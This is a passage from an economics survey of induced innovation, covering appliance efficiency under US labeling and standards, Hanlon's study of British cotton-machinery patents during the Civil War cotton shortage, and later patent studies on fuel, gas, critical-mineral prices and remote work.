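A 1975 law required manufacturers to label appliances with their energy efficiency and yearly energy cost. The deadline was May 1980 for room air conditioners and water heaters, and February 1988 for central air conditioners. Sears printed the same information in its catalog.

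After labeling, energy prices had a larger estimated effect on average efficiency. On a scale where 1 is the theoretically predicted response, the estimate rose from 0.001 to 1.175 for room air conditioners and from 0.326 to 0.577 for water heaters. One explanation is that manufacturers gain from reducing running costs only when buyers can see those costs. *Minimum Energy Efficiency Standards and Appliances* (2016) lists related reasons why energy prices may not influence design, including that some buyers underestimate energy costs and others, such as landlords, will not pay the bill. AI researchers who share a compute allocation may not see the cost of their compute either.

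The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. For room air conditioners, the standard errors are 0.630 before labeling and 0.391 after it, so even their large increase could be due to chance. The increase for water heaters is much smaller than its margin of error. The dates also don't fit well, because in the study the response changes in 1981 for room air conditioners but in 1977 for water heaters, three years before the labeling deadline.

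Central air conditioners serve as a check because they had no labels for almost the whole period. Newell and colleagues found only a small and insignificant increase in the response of central air conditioners after 1981, which makes it less likely that a general change in the appliance market explains the other two results. But that response was already 1.394 without labels, perhaps because people making such a large purchase work out the running costs themselves.

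Minimum standards had a more direct effect. In 1987, Congress passed efficiency standards for room air conditioners and water heaters that took effect in January 1990. Between those dates, average efficiency rose about 2% a year faster than it otherwise would have. Manufacturers added more efficient models, but the main change was that the least efficient ones disappeared, which raises the average even without new designs.

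Standards were also associated with a significant shift toward efficiency in the technology of room air conditioners, but not of water heaters. The study's only measure of the standards is a count of years from 1987 to 1990, so other changes in those years could explain part of the effect. *Do Energy Efficiency Standards Hurt Consumers?*, a study of US appliance sales between 2001 and 2011, offers some support from clothes washers, which became more efficient and more convenient over that period. Standards appeared to speed up that innovation.

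### What the study can show about timing

The results on rate and direction don't show how fast the response was, because Newell and colleagues assumed a three-year delay. Their analysis of average efficiency is more informative about speed because it estimates a separate effect for each year after a price change. The table adds up these effects, again on a scale where 1 is the full response that theory predicts. The figures for room air conditioners and water heaters cover the period after labeling.

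| Years after a price rise | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.39 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | – | 0.34 |
| 3 | 1.01 | – | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.59 | – | – |
| 5 | 1.18 | – | – |

Room air conditioners barely changed in the first two years after energy prices changed, and most of the response came in the third. This fits the three years or more that manufacturers typically needed to introduce new models. Patenting responded about as quickly in Popp's estimates, even though products come later in the innovation process than patents. This again suggests that much of the change in products required no new invention.

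The efficiency of central air conditioners responded fully within a year, with almost half of the response in the year of the price rise. Manufacturers could hardly have designed new models in that time, so it is more likely that the catalog included more of the efficient models that already existed.

The year-by-year pattern is weakly supported. For room air conditioners, the regression estimates 16 coefficients from 35 yearly observations, and energy prices rose and fell only a few times over the period, so there is little variation from which to estimate the timing of the response. It is also hard to see why efficiency would fall back in the fourth year and recover in the fifth. Statistical criteria determined how many years to include for each product, so the blank cells do not show that the response had ended.

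### Other products

Three appliances from one retailer's catalog are a narrow basis for general claims, and they differ widely. Physical limits probably explain part of the weak response in water heaters. If warming a gallon of water by 90°F takes about 750 Btu, the average heater on sale in 1962 already put about 70% of the gas's heat into the water. The 1993 average was about 79%, and a gas burner cannot exceed 100%. An air conditioner moves heat instead of producing it and can move several times as much energy as it uses, so its designers had more room for improvement. The effect of an expensive input on a product therefore depends partly on how far the product is from its technical limit.

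Cars seem to contradict the finding on the rate of innovation. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimated how much the fuel economy of US cars and light trucks improved between 1980 and 2006 for a given weight and engine power. Cars improved fastest in the early 1980s, when gasoline was expensive and fuel-economy standards were rising. A 10% higher gasoline price was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more improvement a year, compared with an average improvement of about 1.9% a year. The relationship was less certain for light trucks.

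The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Knittel had no data on production costs and measured all progress as better fuel economy at a given weight and power. If manufacturers spent more on fuel-saving parts when gasoline was expensive, or moved engineers from cutting production costs to improving fuel economy, his method would show faster progress. Newell and colleagues would count the second case as a change of direction. Knittel tested for changes in spending on technology and judged the resulting bias to be small. However, his estimate of the effect of gasoline prices rests on only 26 yearly observations, and gasoline was expensive in the same early years in which fuel economy standards were rising quickly, so the two effects are hard to separate. He warns against reading too much into the estimate.

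His study is more convincing about how manufacturers used the progress. If weight and power had stayed at their 1980 levels, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% by 2006, but it rose by 15%. Gasoline had become cheaper, and manufacturers used most of the new technology to build heavier and more powerful vehicles. The average passenger car on offer had 111 horsepower in 1980 and 247 in 2006.

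Refrigerators responded less to energy prices than air conditioners did. Cohen and colleagues estimated that a 10% rise in the electricity price reduced the average energy use of models on sale by 2%. For a comparable rise, the response in Newell and colleagues' study was about 9% for room air conditioners after labeling, 7% for central ones and 1% for water heaters. UK refrigerators had carried mandatory energy labels since 1995, so labels alone were not enough to produce a strong response. The price cuts described earlier also halved the effect by keeping inefficient models on sale for longer. Six years may be too short to capture slower redesign. Within that time, the average model lost 3.8% of its freezing space, and withdrawing inefficient models saved more energy than launching new ones.

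## British cotton machinery during the American Civil War

In the energy studies, prices and government policy changed at about the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The effect of prices is easier to isolate in the cotton shortage that the American Civil War caused in Britain. The shortage was large and unexpected, and the British government, committed to free markets, hardly intervened. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) used patents, a machine maker's order books and cotton prices to study how inventors responded.

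The war cut off most of the American cotton that British mills relied on, so they turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to process. Inventors then improved the machines that prepared Indian cotton for spinning. They made the more plentiful substitute easier to use instead of finding ways to use less American cotton. Hicks's theory is about the second kind of invention, which saves the input that has become more expensive.

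### The shortage

Cotton textiles were Britain's largest export. In 1861, the industry employed 456,646 people in England and Wales, nearly a tenth of all manufacturing workers. Cotton doesn't grow in Britain, so the mills imported all their raw cotton. In 1860, 77% of it came from the United States, 17% from India and about 3% each from Brazil and Egypt.

When the war began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports. The blockade was weak at first but tightened as the navy grew. British textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours. Meanwhile, India's share of the cotton supply rose quickly:

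| India's share of | 1860 | 1861 | 1862 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cotton imports | 17% | 34% | 74% |
| Cotton used by British mills | 7% | 15% | 59% |

British mills' use of Indian cotton rose later than imports of it. Hanlon suggests that much of the extra cotton arrived late in 1861, and that mills put off using it for as long as they could.

Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that cotton was not really scarce. He thought mills cut production because they had made more cloth in 1860 and 1861 than they could sell, and he noted that stocks of raw cotton stayed high relative to imports. Hanlon replies that this ratio is misleading, since imports had collapsed and mills were using up their stocks. A glut of cloth also would not explain why mills switched to a worse kind of cotton.

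### Why Indian cotton needed different machines

Raw cotton passes through several machines before spinning. Gins separate the fibers from the seeds, usually in the country where the cotton grows. At the mill, openers beat the compressed cotton until it is loose. Scutchers beat it again, remove more impurities and form it into a continuous sheet. Carding machines then thoroughly separate the fibers from one another and give most cotton its final cleaning.

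Indian cotton was difficult to prepare for spinning. Its seeds were unusually small and clung to the fiber. Indian producers removed them with the churka, a hand-operated device that was slow and often ineffective, while the American saw gin cut up fibers that were already short. Exporters pressed the cotton tightly for the long voyage, which made it hard to loosen. It also contained more leaf than American cotton, and middlemen added dirt or salt water to increase its weight.

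Hanlon therefore expected the shortage to affect three types of cotton machinery: (1) gins, (2) openers and scutchers, and (3) the parts of carding machines that remove dirt.

### How patenting changed

Hanlon compared patents for these three types with patents for 19 other types of preparation and spinning machinery, such as spindles and bobbins, from 1855 to 1876. He dated each patent by its application. Britain did not examine applications at the time, so the counts include nearly every invention for which someone paid the £25 fee.

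Before the war, patents for the three affected types amounted to about 4–6% of those for the other 19 types. The figure peaked at more than 15% in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867.

To estimate the size of the increase, Hanlon averaged each type's yearly patents over three periods: before the war (1855–1860), during it (1861–1865) and after it (1866–1876). He then fitted the model

log P = type effect + period effect + β × (affected type in wartime),

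where P is the average yearly number of patents for one machine type in one period. The type effect allows for some machines always attracting more patents than others, and the period effect allows for changes common to all 22 types. The remaining wartime change in the affected types is β.

The estimate of β is 1.127, with a standard error of 0.276. Since e^1.127 is about 3.1, the affected types received roughly three times as many patents during the war as they would have if they had followed the same trend as the other types. Comparing the war only with the years before it gives an estimate of 1.254, or about 3.5 times. Patenting in the affected types was unusually low just before the war, perhaps because the Indian Rebellion of 1857–58 had disrupted supplies, so this figure probably overstates the effect.

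With only three affected types, ordinary standard errors can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Hanlon therefore repeated the analysis for all 1,540 possible sets of three types, treating each set as the affected one, and almost none produced an estimate as large as the actual one. A much stricter test gave p-values of 0.044 and 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Hanlon's *Supplement to "Necessity Is the Mother of Invention"* (2015) gives separate estimates for each type, but these are less certain because neither small-sample correction works well on a single type.

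| Machine type | Patents, 1855–1876 | Wartime patenting relative to the other 19 types | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carding, dirt removal | 53 | 2.9 times | Rose first |
| Openers and scutchers for cotton | 195 | 1.8 times | Peaked in 1862–63 |
| Gins | 122 | 5.5 times | Peaked in 1863–64 |

The large increase for gins partly reflects a bigger market for gins in general, as well as the peculiarities of Indian cotton. Many existing gins were stuck in the American South, and every other cotton-growing country needed more of them for its expanding crop. British firms sold gins to Egypt, Turkey, Syria and Brazil, as well as to traders who probably shipped them on to India. The average increase for the other two types is still substantial, at about 2.3 times.

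Patents did not increase for weaving and finishing machinery or in Britain's other technology categories. Total patents for preparation and spinning machinery rose substantially, so the new work on Indian cotton did not simply replace other work on the same kind of machinery. These counts don't rule out that inventors neglected other fields.

Hanlon also checked the quality of the extra patents. Owners had to pay £50 after three years to keep a patent in force, and they did so for just under 18% of patents. For these renewed patents alone, the estimate of β is 1.343, an increase of about 3.8 times. The increase also appears among patents that came up for renewal after the war, so some owners expected their inventions to remain valuable in peacetime. Patents selected for description in *Newton's London Journal*, a contemporary periodical, increased about 2.4 times.

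These checks make it unlikely that the surge consisted mostly of worthless filings, but they involve few patents, and neither result is statistically significant on the stricter test (p = 0.125 for renewed patents and p = 0.204 for patents in the journal).

### Quick modifications and slower new designs

The speed of the response depended on how much inventors had to change. Many patents for carding machines, openers and scutchers covered a modified part or an adjustment to a well-understood system, and mills could often fit the improvement to machines they already owned. The order books of Dobson & Barlow, a large textile machinery firm in Bolton, record 53 wartime orders to alter existing carding machines, covering at least 1,085 machines. The surviving prewar records, which run only from November 1860 to March 1861, contain no such orders. Sales of new carding machines were modest during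 the war, so mills seem to have preferred altering their old machines, which was cheaper and quicker.

Gins took longer because many of the patents covered entirely new machines, some of which used a new principle for removing seeds. British manufacturers also had little experience with gins, because American producers mostly used American-made ones and Indian producers used simple local devices. Dobson & Barlow had apparently not made gins before the war.

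Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* finds a similar reliance on existing knowledge in other crises. During the Second World War, for example, US aircraft manufacturers became much more productive, largely by adopting production lines and other methods that had already worked elsewhere. People in a crisis have little time to wait for new basic knowledge, so the first improvements usually come from what they already know.

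Even the gin patents peaked within two to three years of the start of the war, whereas US energy patents took about five years to peak after the 1973 embargo. The cotton shock was much more severe, since mills lost most of their main input within about a year. Inventors also faced well-defined mechanical problems and worked in one of Britain's most inventive industries. Textile inventions made up over 11% of all British patents between 1855 and 1883. Earlier gin inventors had often responded to market changes within one to three years, so the wartime speed was normal for this industry and may not be typical of others.

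### New gins and less waste

Dobson & Barlow produced four gin designs in about four years. It began with the Excelsior gin in 1862, moved to the Macarthy gin, then introduced the Improved Portable Hand Gin in December 1863 and the Knife Roller Gin in 1865. The firm filed a gin patent in November 1863, a month before the hand gin appeared, and two more in January 1865, shortly before it began switching to the Knife Roller. Inventors could use an invention as soon as they had applied for a patent, so there was little delay between filing and production.

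However, the firm's four designs were not all new inventions. It seems to have used publicly available designs at first, and the original Macarthy gin was patented in the US in 1840. The firm's early gin sales are therefore better evidence of rapid adoption than of rapid invention. The two later designs are more likely to have been new, although Hanlon could not be certain which machines the firm's patents covered.

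The best evidence that the new machinery worked is a fall in the amount of cotton that mills wasted. Hanlon measured waste as the weight of raw cotton that mills used minus the weight of yarn they produced, so it includes both the dirt they removed and the fiber they damaged.

He had waste figures only for the whole industry, so he inferred the waste rate of Indian cotton from how those figures changed between 1860 and 1862. If the growing use of Indian cotton caused the entire rise in waste over those two years, mills lost about 22% of Indian cotton by weight and 9.6% of other cotton. By 1866–1868, his estimate for Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%, which is 19–30% lower.

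Mills saved less raw cotton than these percentages suggest. At a waste rate of 22%, a mill needs 1.28 pounds of raw cotton to make a pound of yarn. At 15.5–17.9%, it needs 1.18–1.22 pounds, which is 5–8% less. Over the same years, Hanlon's estimate of waste from other cotton, most of it American, rose slightly to around 10%, so mills had not learned to get more yarn from a pound of American cotton.

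Some of the fall in waste after 1862 may have come from practice and cleaner cotton rather than new machinery. In 1862, mill workers were still unfamiliar with Indian cotton, and a Bombay newspaper complained that high prices were encouraging traders to adulterate it more than before. Greater care to avoid waste is a less likely explanation, because cotton was already expensive in 1862 and was becoming cheaper by 1866.

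### Why inventors worked on the plentiful cotton

Hicks's proposition suggests that inventors should have looked for ways to use less American cotton, the input that had become scarce. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains why they might instead work on the more plentiful input. When one input becomes more plentiful relative to another, two effects influence inventors. The price effect encourages work on the scarce input, because goods made from it sell for more. The market size effect encourages work on the plentiful input, because a larger supply creates more demand for machines that process it.

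In the version of the theory that Hanlon uses, the value of a new machine design for one kind of cotton is proportional to

p^(1/α) × Z,

where Z is the quantity of that cotton, p is the price of the cloth made from it, and α is raw cotton's share of production costs. More Indian cotton increases Z but lowers p. How far p falls depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, here between Indian and American cotton. If buyers readily accept one in place of the other, p falls only a little and the market size effect wins.

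In the theory, when σ is above 1, inventors respond to a more plentiful input by improving the technology for using it. When σ is above 2, they improve that technology so much that the input's price eventually rises relative to the other input's, even though the input has become more plentiful. Acemoglu calls this strong induced bias.

In the simplest version of the model, suppose the supply of Indian cotton relative to American cotton is multiplied by m. The relative price of Indian cotton is first multiplied by m^(−1/σ). The technology for Indian cotton relative to that for American cotton is eventually multiplied by m^(σ−1), and the relative price ends up at m^(σ−2) times its original level. The table shows what happens when the relative supply doubles.

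| σ | Relative price before technology responds | Relative technology for Indian cotton | Relative price after technology responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −75% | −29% | −65% |
| 1.5 | −37% | +41% | −29% |
| 2 | −29% | +100% | 0% |
| 2.5 | −24% | +183% | +41% |

The top row is the case closest to Hicks, in which inventors concentrate on the scarce input. If labor becomes plentiful in AI research while compute stays scarce, the same theory predicts more work on saving compute when σ is below 1 and more work on making AI labor productive when σ is above 1. Existing estimates of σ for AI research fall on both sides of 1.

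The threshold for strong induced bias also depends on how much inventors working on one input learn from advances in the technology for the other. *Directed Technical Change in Labor and Environmental Economics* (Hémous and Olsen, 2021) puts the threshold at 2 − δ, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when inventors learn less from the other technology. If δ were 0.3, the relative price would rise whenever σ was above 1.7.

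### The price of Indian cotton

Hanlon tested for strong induced bias by comparing the price of Indian cotton with that of a similar low grade of American cotton. The table gives the ratio of the two prices, calculated from his regression estimates.

| Period | Indian price as a share of the American price |
|---|---|
| 1852–1858 average | 84% |
| 1860 | 91% |
| 1861 | 82% |
| 1862 | 76% |
| 1863 | 88% |
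| 1865 | 84% |
| 1867 | 91% |
| 1870 | 94% |
| 1874 | 79% |

The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton fell as Indian cotton replaced American, began to recover in October 1862 and was back above its 1850s average in 1863. It stayed near or above that average until 1873. The wartime recovery was incomplete when measured against 1860, a year when Indian cotton was unusually expensive. The increase over the 1850s average is clearest after the war, from 1866 onward.

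The relative price of Indian cotton was similar in 1858 and 1866, even though Britain imported 361,000 bales of it in 1858, after the Indian Rebellion, and 1,866,610 bales in 1866, when American cotton was also scarcer. Unless something had made mills want Indian cotton more, such a large increase in supply should have lowered its relative price.

Brazilian and Egyptian cotton provide another check, because both also became more plentiful relative to American cotton but had markets too small to attract much invention. Their prices relative to American cotton fell at the start of the war, as India's did, but stayed low while India's recovered. The main exception was Egyptian cotton in 1865–1867, when a poor harvest raised its price. Between 1863 and 1865, the ratio of Indian to American cotton prices was 0.21 to 0.25 higher than it would have been if it had moved like the Brazilian and Egyptian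 ratios.

These varieties are an imperfect comparison because they were better than most American cotton, while Indian cotton was worse. If all cotton prices rise by the same number of pence, the prices of better and worse cotton can move in opposite directions relative to American cotton, even without any invention. Suppose American cotton costs 8 pence a pound, Indian cotton 6.7 pence and Brazilian cotton 10 pence. If all three rise by 16 pence, the Indian price goes from 84% to 95% of the American price, while the Brazilian price falls from 125% to 108%.

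Hanlon compared each variety with a similar grade of American cotton, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the grades did not match exactly. The evidence from later years is more convincing, because Indian cotton kept its advantage over the other varieties until 1873, even though cotton prices began to fall in 1866.

The early recovery is also hard to attribute to machines already in use. In October 1862, the war was 18 months old, gin patents had not yet peaked, and mills were still wasting a great deal of Indian cotton. Hanlon answers that many useful patents already existed, and that traders, who could store cotton for up to a year, would pay more for it if they expected better machines. This is plausible, but the cotton market had been in a panic from May to September, and the recovery began just as the panic ended. The timing is therefore weak evidence of how quickly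 the new machines affected production.

### How well the theory fits

The estimates of σ are too imprecise to test either threshold. Douglas Irwin's estimate of 1.96 is almost exactly at the upper threshold, but its standard error is 0.80, so values from about 0.4 to 3.5 are plausible. Hanlon applied the same method to other data and periods and obtained estimates from 1.32 to 2.38.

He also used the length of the American growing season to isolate changes in supply unrelated to demand. This method gave estimates of σ from about 13 to 55. Values this high are hard to reconcile with the simple model. Even at a σ of 13, the model implies that doubling the relative supply of Indian cotton would eventually raise its relative price more than a thousandfold.

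The same difficulty arises with modern data. *Aggregate Elasticity of Substitution between Skills* (Jerzmanowski and Tamura, 2020) uses data from 32 countries to estimate σ between more and less educated workers. The estimates range from 1.8 to 2.6, and only some exceed the threshold for strong induced bias. Hanlon accepts that the cotton estimates are not good enough for a formal test. The price recovery fits the theory if σ was near or above 2, but it isn't independent evidence that σ was that high.

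The theory also describes where technology and prices settle in the long run, whereas the war lasted four years. Hanlon considers learning by doing a serious alternative. Once firms began making machines for Indian cotton, they may have discovered improvements through practice rather than through research chosen for its expected profit. The two explanations have different implications for speed, because firms can learn from practice only after they start using the substitute. Hanlon finds less support for the idea that inventors wanted to reduce waste of any kind, since patents for combing machines, another major source of waste, did not increase.

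### How long inventors expected the shortage to last

Many people in Britain expected the war's effects to last, though in retrospect it looks like a temporary shock. They doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. In August 1862, *The Economist* predicted that Southern cotton would be scarcer and more expensive "for some time to come and perhaps for ever". Inventors who believed this had reason to develop machines that would take years to pay for themselves. If everyone had expected the shortage to end quickly, inventors might still have modified carding machines but developed fewer new gins.

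Those who expected a long disruption were partly right. Imports of American cotton remained low until 1870, and Britain kept buying large amounts of Indian cotton into the mid-1870s, but by the end of that decade India's share of British imports had returned to its prewar level. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, had made it easier to ship Indian cotton to continental Europe, where mills could buy the same British machinery. The inventions may have been worth more to those mills, and to mills in India and Japan, than to the British mills that needed them during the war.

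## Later patent studies on fuel prices, scarce minerals and remote work

Popp's US energy estimates depend on one long rise and fall in prices, and Hanlon's cotton estimates depend on one war. Later researchers compared industries, countries or minerals whose prices moved differently in the same year, so they were less likely to mistake the effects of a worldwide recession or a general rise in environmental concern for an effect of prices. Most of their main estimates imply that a lasting 1% price rise increases the relevant patents by 0.2–0.6%, which includes Popp's 0.354, but the researchers disagree more about timing.

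### Energy prices across industries

Ley, Stucki and Woerter (2016), in *The Impact of Energy Prices on Green Innovation*, matched patents to ten manufacturing industries in 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, from 1980 to 2009. They defined green technology using an OECD list that includes solar panels, fuel cells, efficient lighting and pollution control. They counted only inventions with at least one international application, which excludes some trivial ideas because international applications cost more than national ones.

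Each industry's energy price is an average of the prices of electricity, fuel oil and natural gas, weighted by how much of each the industry uses. Because a paper mill and a chemical plant use different mixes, their energy prices diverge even within one country. The regression removes anything that affects all of a country's industries in the same year, such as a recession or a general research subsidy, and uses the remaining differences between industries.

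A 10% rise in the average energy price of the previous five years was associated with 3.4% more green patents and a 4.8% higher ratio of green to other patents, which implies that other patents fell by about 1.4%. Total patenting barely changed, so innovation shifted toward green technology with no sign of speeding up.

The result depends heavily on the controls. Without adjusting for each year's national events, the elasticity for green patents falls from 0.34 to 0.14 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ley and colleagues conclude that these events had obscured part of the price effect. Other versions of the analysis gave 0.22, 0.20 and 0.15, and they accept that their main figure may be too high. But adding steam coal to the energy price raised the estimate to 0.68.

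Another weakness of the price measure is that it rises when an industry switches to electricity, which costs more per unit of energy than oil or gas, even if no fuel has become more expensive. Whatever caused the switch might also have increased the industry's green patents.

The elasticity was 0.14 for the price one year earlier and 0.24 for the price five years earlier. This is consistent with a slow response, but it doesn't show how the response developed over time, because Ley and colleagues tested each lag in a separate regression. Energy prices change slowly, so the estimate for the price five years earlier can also reflect the effect of prices in the years since.

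### Cars

*Fueling the Innovative Process* (Crabb and Johnson, 2007), the working paper for a 2010 article, used monthly data to study how US car patents responded to oil prices between 1980 and 1999. It adopted Popp's geometric lag model and estimated λ at 0.908 a month, which compounds to about 0.31 a year, compared with Popp's 0.829. The implied mean lag is about ten months and the median about seven, so car inventors seem to have responded several times faster than energy inventors in general.

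Part of this speed comes from the model, because Crabb and Johnson gave no weight to prices more than two years old, so a slower response could not have shown up. The period also contains only a few large oil price movements, and using monthly data adds observations but no new shocks.

The size of the effect is unclear. Crabb and Johnson write that a rise of $5 a barrel, about 12 cents a gallon, would immediately increase energy-saving patents by 9%, with many times that to follow. Their printed equation implies much less. Its coefficient on the domestic oil price, 0.322, describes the whole response once past prices have caught up, so a 12-cent rise eventually adds about 4% if the logarithms are natural, or 9% if they are base ten. The 9% they describe as immediate therefore looks like the complete response. At the average oil price in their data, the two readings correspond to long-run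 elasticities of about 0.24 and 0.54.

They found no significant effect of changes in the retail price of gasoline, the price drivers pay. But retail and crude oil prices move together, and the regression can hardly separate them, so this doesn't show that drivers' costs are irrelevant. Their patent count also includes the entire US patent class for internal combustion engines, and many inventions in that class save no fuel.

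*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) separated clean car patents, such as those for electric and hybrid vehicles, from dirty ones for combustion engines. Higher fuel prices increased clean patenting and reduced dirty patenting. Ley and colleagues report that in the 2012 working paper, which covers patents from 1978 to 2007, changes in fuel taxes had a similar effect to changes in the full price. The price effect was stronger in firms that held many dirty patents.

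That last finding suggests that a firm with a long history in one technology can still redirect its research. But it can do so by hiring engineers who already work in the new field, without any of its existing engineers switching.

### Natural gas prices and individual inventors

Dugoua and Gerarden (2025), in *Induced innovation, inventors, and the energy transition*, followed individual inventors of electricity technology instead of firms. They asked whether expensive natural gas leads to more invention in renewable and nuclear power, which compete with it. These inventions replace gas rather than making gas plants use less of it, so the case is closer to the British work on Indian cotton than to the development of more efficient air conditioners.

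Gas is costly to ship, so its price differs widely between countries. The shale boom, for example, made gas much cheaper in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere for many years. In their October 2023 working paper, Dugoua and Gerarden assigned each inventor a gas price based on where the inventor's employers patented, then tracked 110,454 people who had already filed a clean patent.

A 10% rise in the previous year's gas price led these inventors to file about 5% more clean patents. When Dugoua and Gerarden included prices from the previous three years, the total response was 5–6.5%, so most of it came within a year. In an earlier draft, they explain that they chose short lags partly because Aghion and co-authors had found a one-year lag reasonable for car firms.

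They also cite a survey in which inventors reported spending, on average, less than two years on the research behind a patent application. For 80% to 90% of patents, the research took three years or less. Research time therefore cannot explain all of Popp's mean lag of nearly five years. The rest may reflect doubts about whether high prices will last, or the time needed to bring people into the field.

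When Dugoua and Gerarden used only the price change from the shale boom, the elasticity was 0.51 for a simple count of patents and 0.96 when they gave more weight to frequently cited ones. They suggest that a price change that everyone expects to last has more influence on ambitious research. Gas became cheaper in this episode, so the estimate measures how much inventors cut back. They might not expand as readily after a price rise.

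The standard errors are also too small, because they count each inventor as separate evidence even though inventors in the same country face much the same gas price. The shale estimate in effect compares two countries, the United States and Canada, with the others before and after a single date.

### How specialization slows redirection

Most energy inventors stay in one field. In an average year between 1990 and 2019, 30% of active energy inventors had recently patented only in clean technology, 60% only in what Dugoua and Gerarden call grey or dirty technology (mostly burning fuel or waste), and 10% in both.

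Dugoua and Gerarden simulated ten years of gas prices 54% above their 2014 level, roughly the effect of a carbon price of $51 a ton, to see who would produce the extra inventions. In the simulation, clean patenting rose by 26%. The table compares each group's usual share of clean patents with its share of the increase.

| Inventor's earlier patents | Share of all clean patents | Share of the increase |
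|---|---|---|
| Clean energy | 46% | 71% |
| None | 32% | 23% |
| Outside energy | 19% | −1% |
| Grey or dirty energy only | 4% | 7% |

People from outside energy normally file almost a fifth of clean patents, but higher gas prices did not attract more of them. Inventors of combustion technology did respond, but so few move into clean technology that they contribute little. When the model included only one year of past prices and the price rise was 71%, people already in the field accounted for an even larger share, 81%.

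Specialization limits how fast innovation can shift, because the fastest response has to come from people who already know the field. If a field has 1,000 inventors and a price rise makes each of them 5% more productive, it gains the equivalent of 50 inventors. Any larger gain requires newcomers, who must first learn the field, and those with experience elsewhere lose the value of their old expertise when they move. Dugoua and Gerarden also point to evidence that biomedical scientists find it hard to change topics.

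The estimates for newcomers fit this account. The elasticity for the number of first-time patentees in clean energy was 0.26 with one year of past prices and 0.62 with three. Patent records don't show education or earlier jobs, so some of these people may have worked in the field for years before their first patent. The simulation could overstate the total response if each additional inventor is harder to recruit than the last.

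### Minerals for batteries and electronics

Bastianin, Castelnovo and colleagues (2026), in *Induced Innovation in Critical Mineral Saving Technologies*, looked for inventions that save the scarce input itself. They searched patents filed at the European Patent Office from 1978 to 2020 for 48 materials used in batteries, wind turbines and other green technologies, including lithium, cobalt and the rare earths. They counted a patent as mineral-saving if one sentence of its title or abstract contained a listed material, verb and object, such as "cobalt", "reduce" and "consumption", and then checked the matches by hand.

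Of the 144,980 patents that mention one of these materials, only 765 counted as mineral-saving. The regression has 760 yearly observations across 20 minerals or groups of minerals, or about one mineral-saving patent per observation, so a few more or fewer patents can change a mineral's share a great deal.

The table shows how the share of mineral-saving patents responded to the price of the mineral one, two and three years earlier.

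| Price from | 1981–2020 | 1990–2020 | 2000–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year earlier | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 years earlier | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 years earlier | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Total elasticity | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Almost none of the measured response came in the first year, and about three quarters came in the third. The yearly estimates for the full period are too imprecise to rely on individually. None is statistically significant, and their total is significant only at the 10% level. The third-year effect is clearer in the data from 1990 onward. The response was still growing in the last year the model includes, so more of it may have come later, and the total may be too low.

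Higher prices did not increase patents that merely use the minerals. Bastianin and colleagues also tested 6,246 patents for recycling and metal processing that did not mention saving a particular mineral, and found no response to prices. This second test is hard to interpret because its standard error is about 400 times smaller than the standard error for mineral-saving patents, which suggests that they measured the outcome on a different scale.

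The average also hides large differences between minerals. The elasticity was 0.24 for battery minerals and 0.92 for rare earths, but only 0.10 for the rest, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for rare earths is probably less precise than it looks, because the data contain only 20 price series, so the 17 rare earths must share one or a few of them. It also probably depends heavily on a single episode, the price spike that followed China's export restrictions in 2010.

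New technology could be raising mineral prices rather than responding to them. Electric cars, for instance, increase both the demand for cobalt and the interest in using less of it. Bastianin and colleagues therefore isolated price changes that came from unexpected energy inflation in the countries that mine each mineral. With this method, the estimated elasticity was 1.38, about ten times the comparable ordinary estimate of 0.13.

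They treat 1.38 as an upper bound, and it may partly measure a response to expensive energy. Energy inflation in mining countries often reflects a worldwide rise in energy prices, which makes recycling metal more attractive regardless of the price of ore. More than 60% of the mineral-saving patents involve metallurgy, and the analysis does not control for every worldwide event in a given year.

The share of mineral-saving patents is only about 2%, so even a large relative increase is small in absolute terms. Doubling mineral prices would raise the share to 2.5% on the ordinary estimate and to 5.2% on the higher one.

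### Rare earths after China's export restrictions

In 2010 China restricted exports of rare earths, much as the United States later restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each industry depended on rare earths and used a language model to classify the related patents. They found that industries more exposed to the restrictions increased their rare-earth innovation and their exports relative to less exposed ones.

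Rare earths are hard to replace, so Acemoglu's theory predicts more work on using less of them. Alfaro and colleagues do describe a worldwide surge in inventions that use rare earths more efficiently.

The comparison shows which industries responded more, but not how much innovation grew in total, because less exposed industries may have responded too. In the study's economic model, new technology offsets the welfare losses from the restrictions. This calculated result depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the patents. The study does not independently support the high rare-earth elasticity of Bastianin and colleagues, because both draw on the same shock.

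### Remote work in 2020

The fastest documented shift came after lockdowns made meeting in person impossible or dangerous for many people. Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova (2021), in *COVID-19 Shifted Patent Applications toward Technologies That Support Working from Home*, found that the share of new US patent applications supporting remote work more than doubled between January and September 2020. Meeting in person has no market price, and although its shadow price rose sharply, nobody can say by what percentage, so there is no elasticity to compare with the others.

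Research usually takes longer than eight months to lead to a patent application, so many of the applications must have come from projects already under way or from quick adaptations of existing software and equipment. Popp explained the rush of solar patents in 1974 similarly. Video calls and shared documents were mature products by 2020, and millions of new users were discovering their faults at the same time.

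The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after its earliest filing date, so the late-2020 applications that were already public when the study appeared in 2021 probably included many that built on earlier filings. The doubling is good evidence that inventors and their lawyers quickly gave priority to remote work, but weaker evidence that they quickly invented much that was new.

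### Negative results from agriculture

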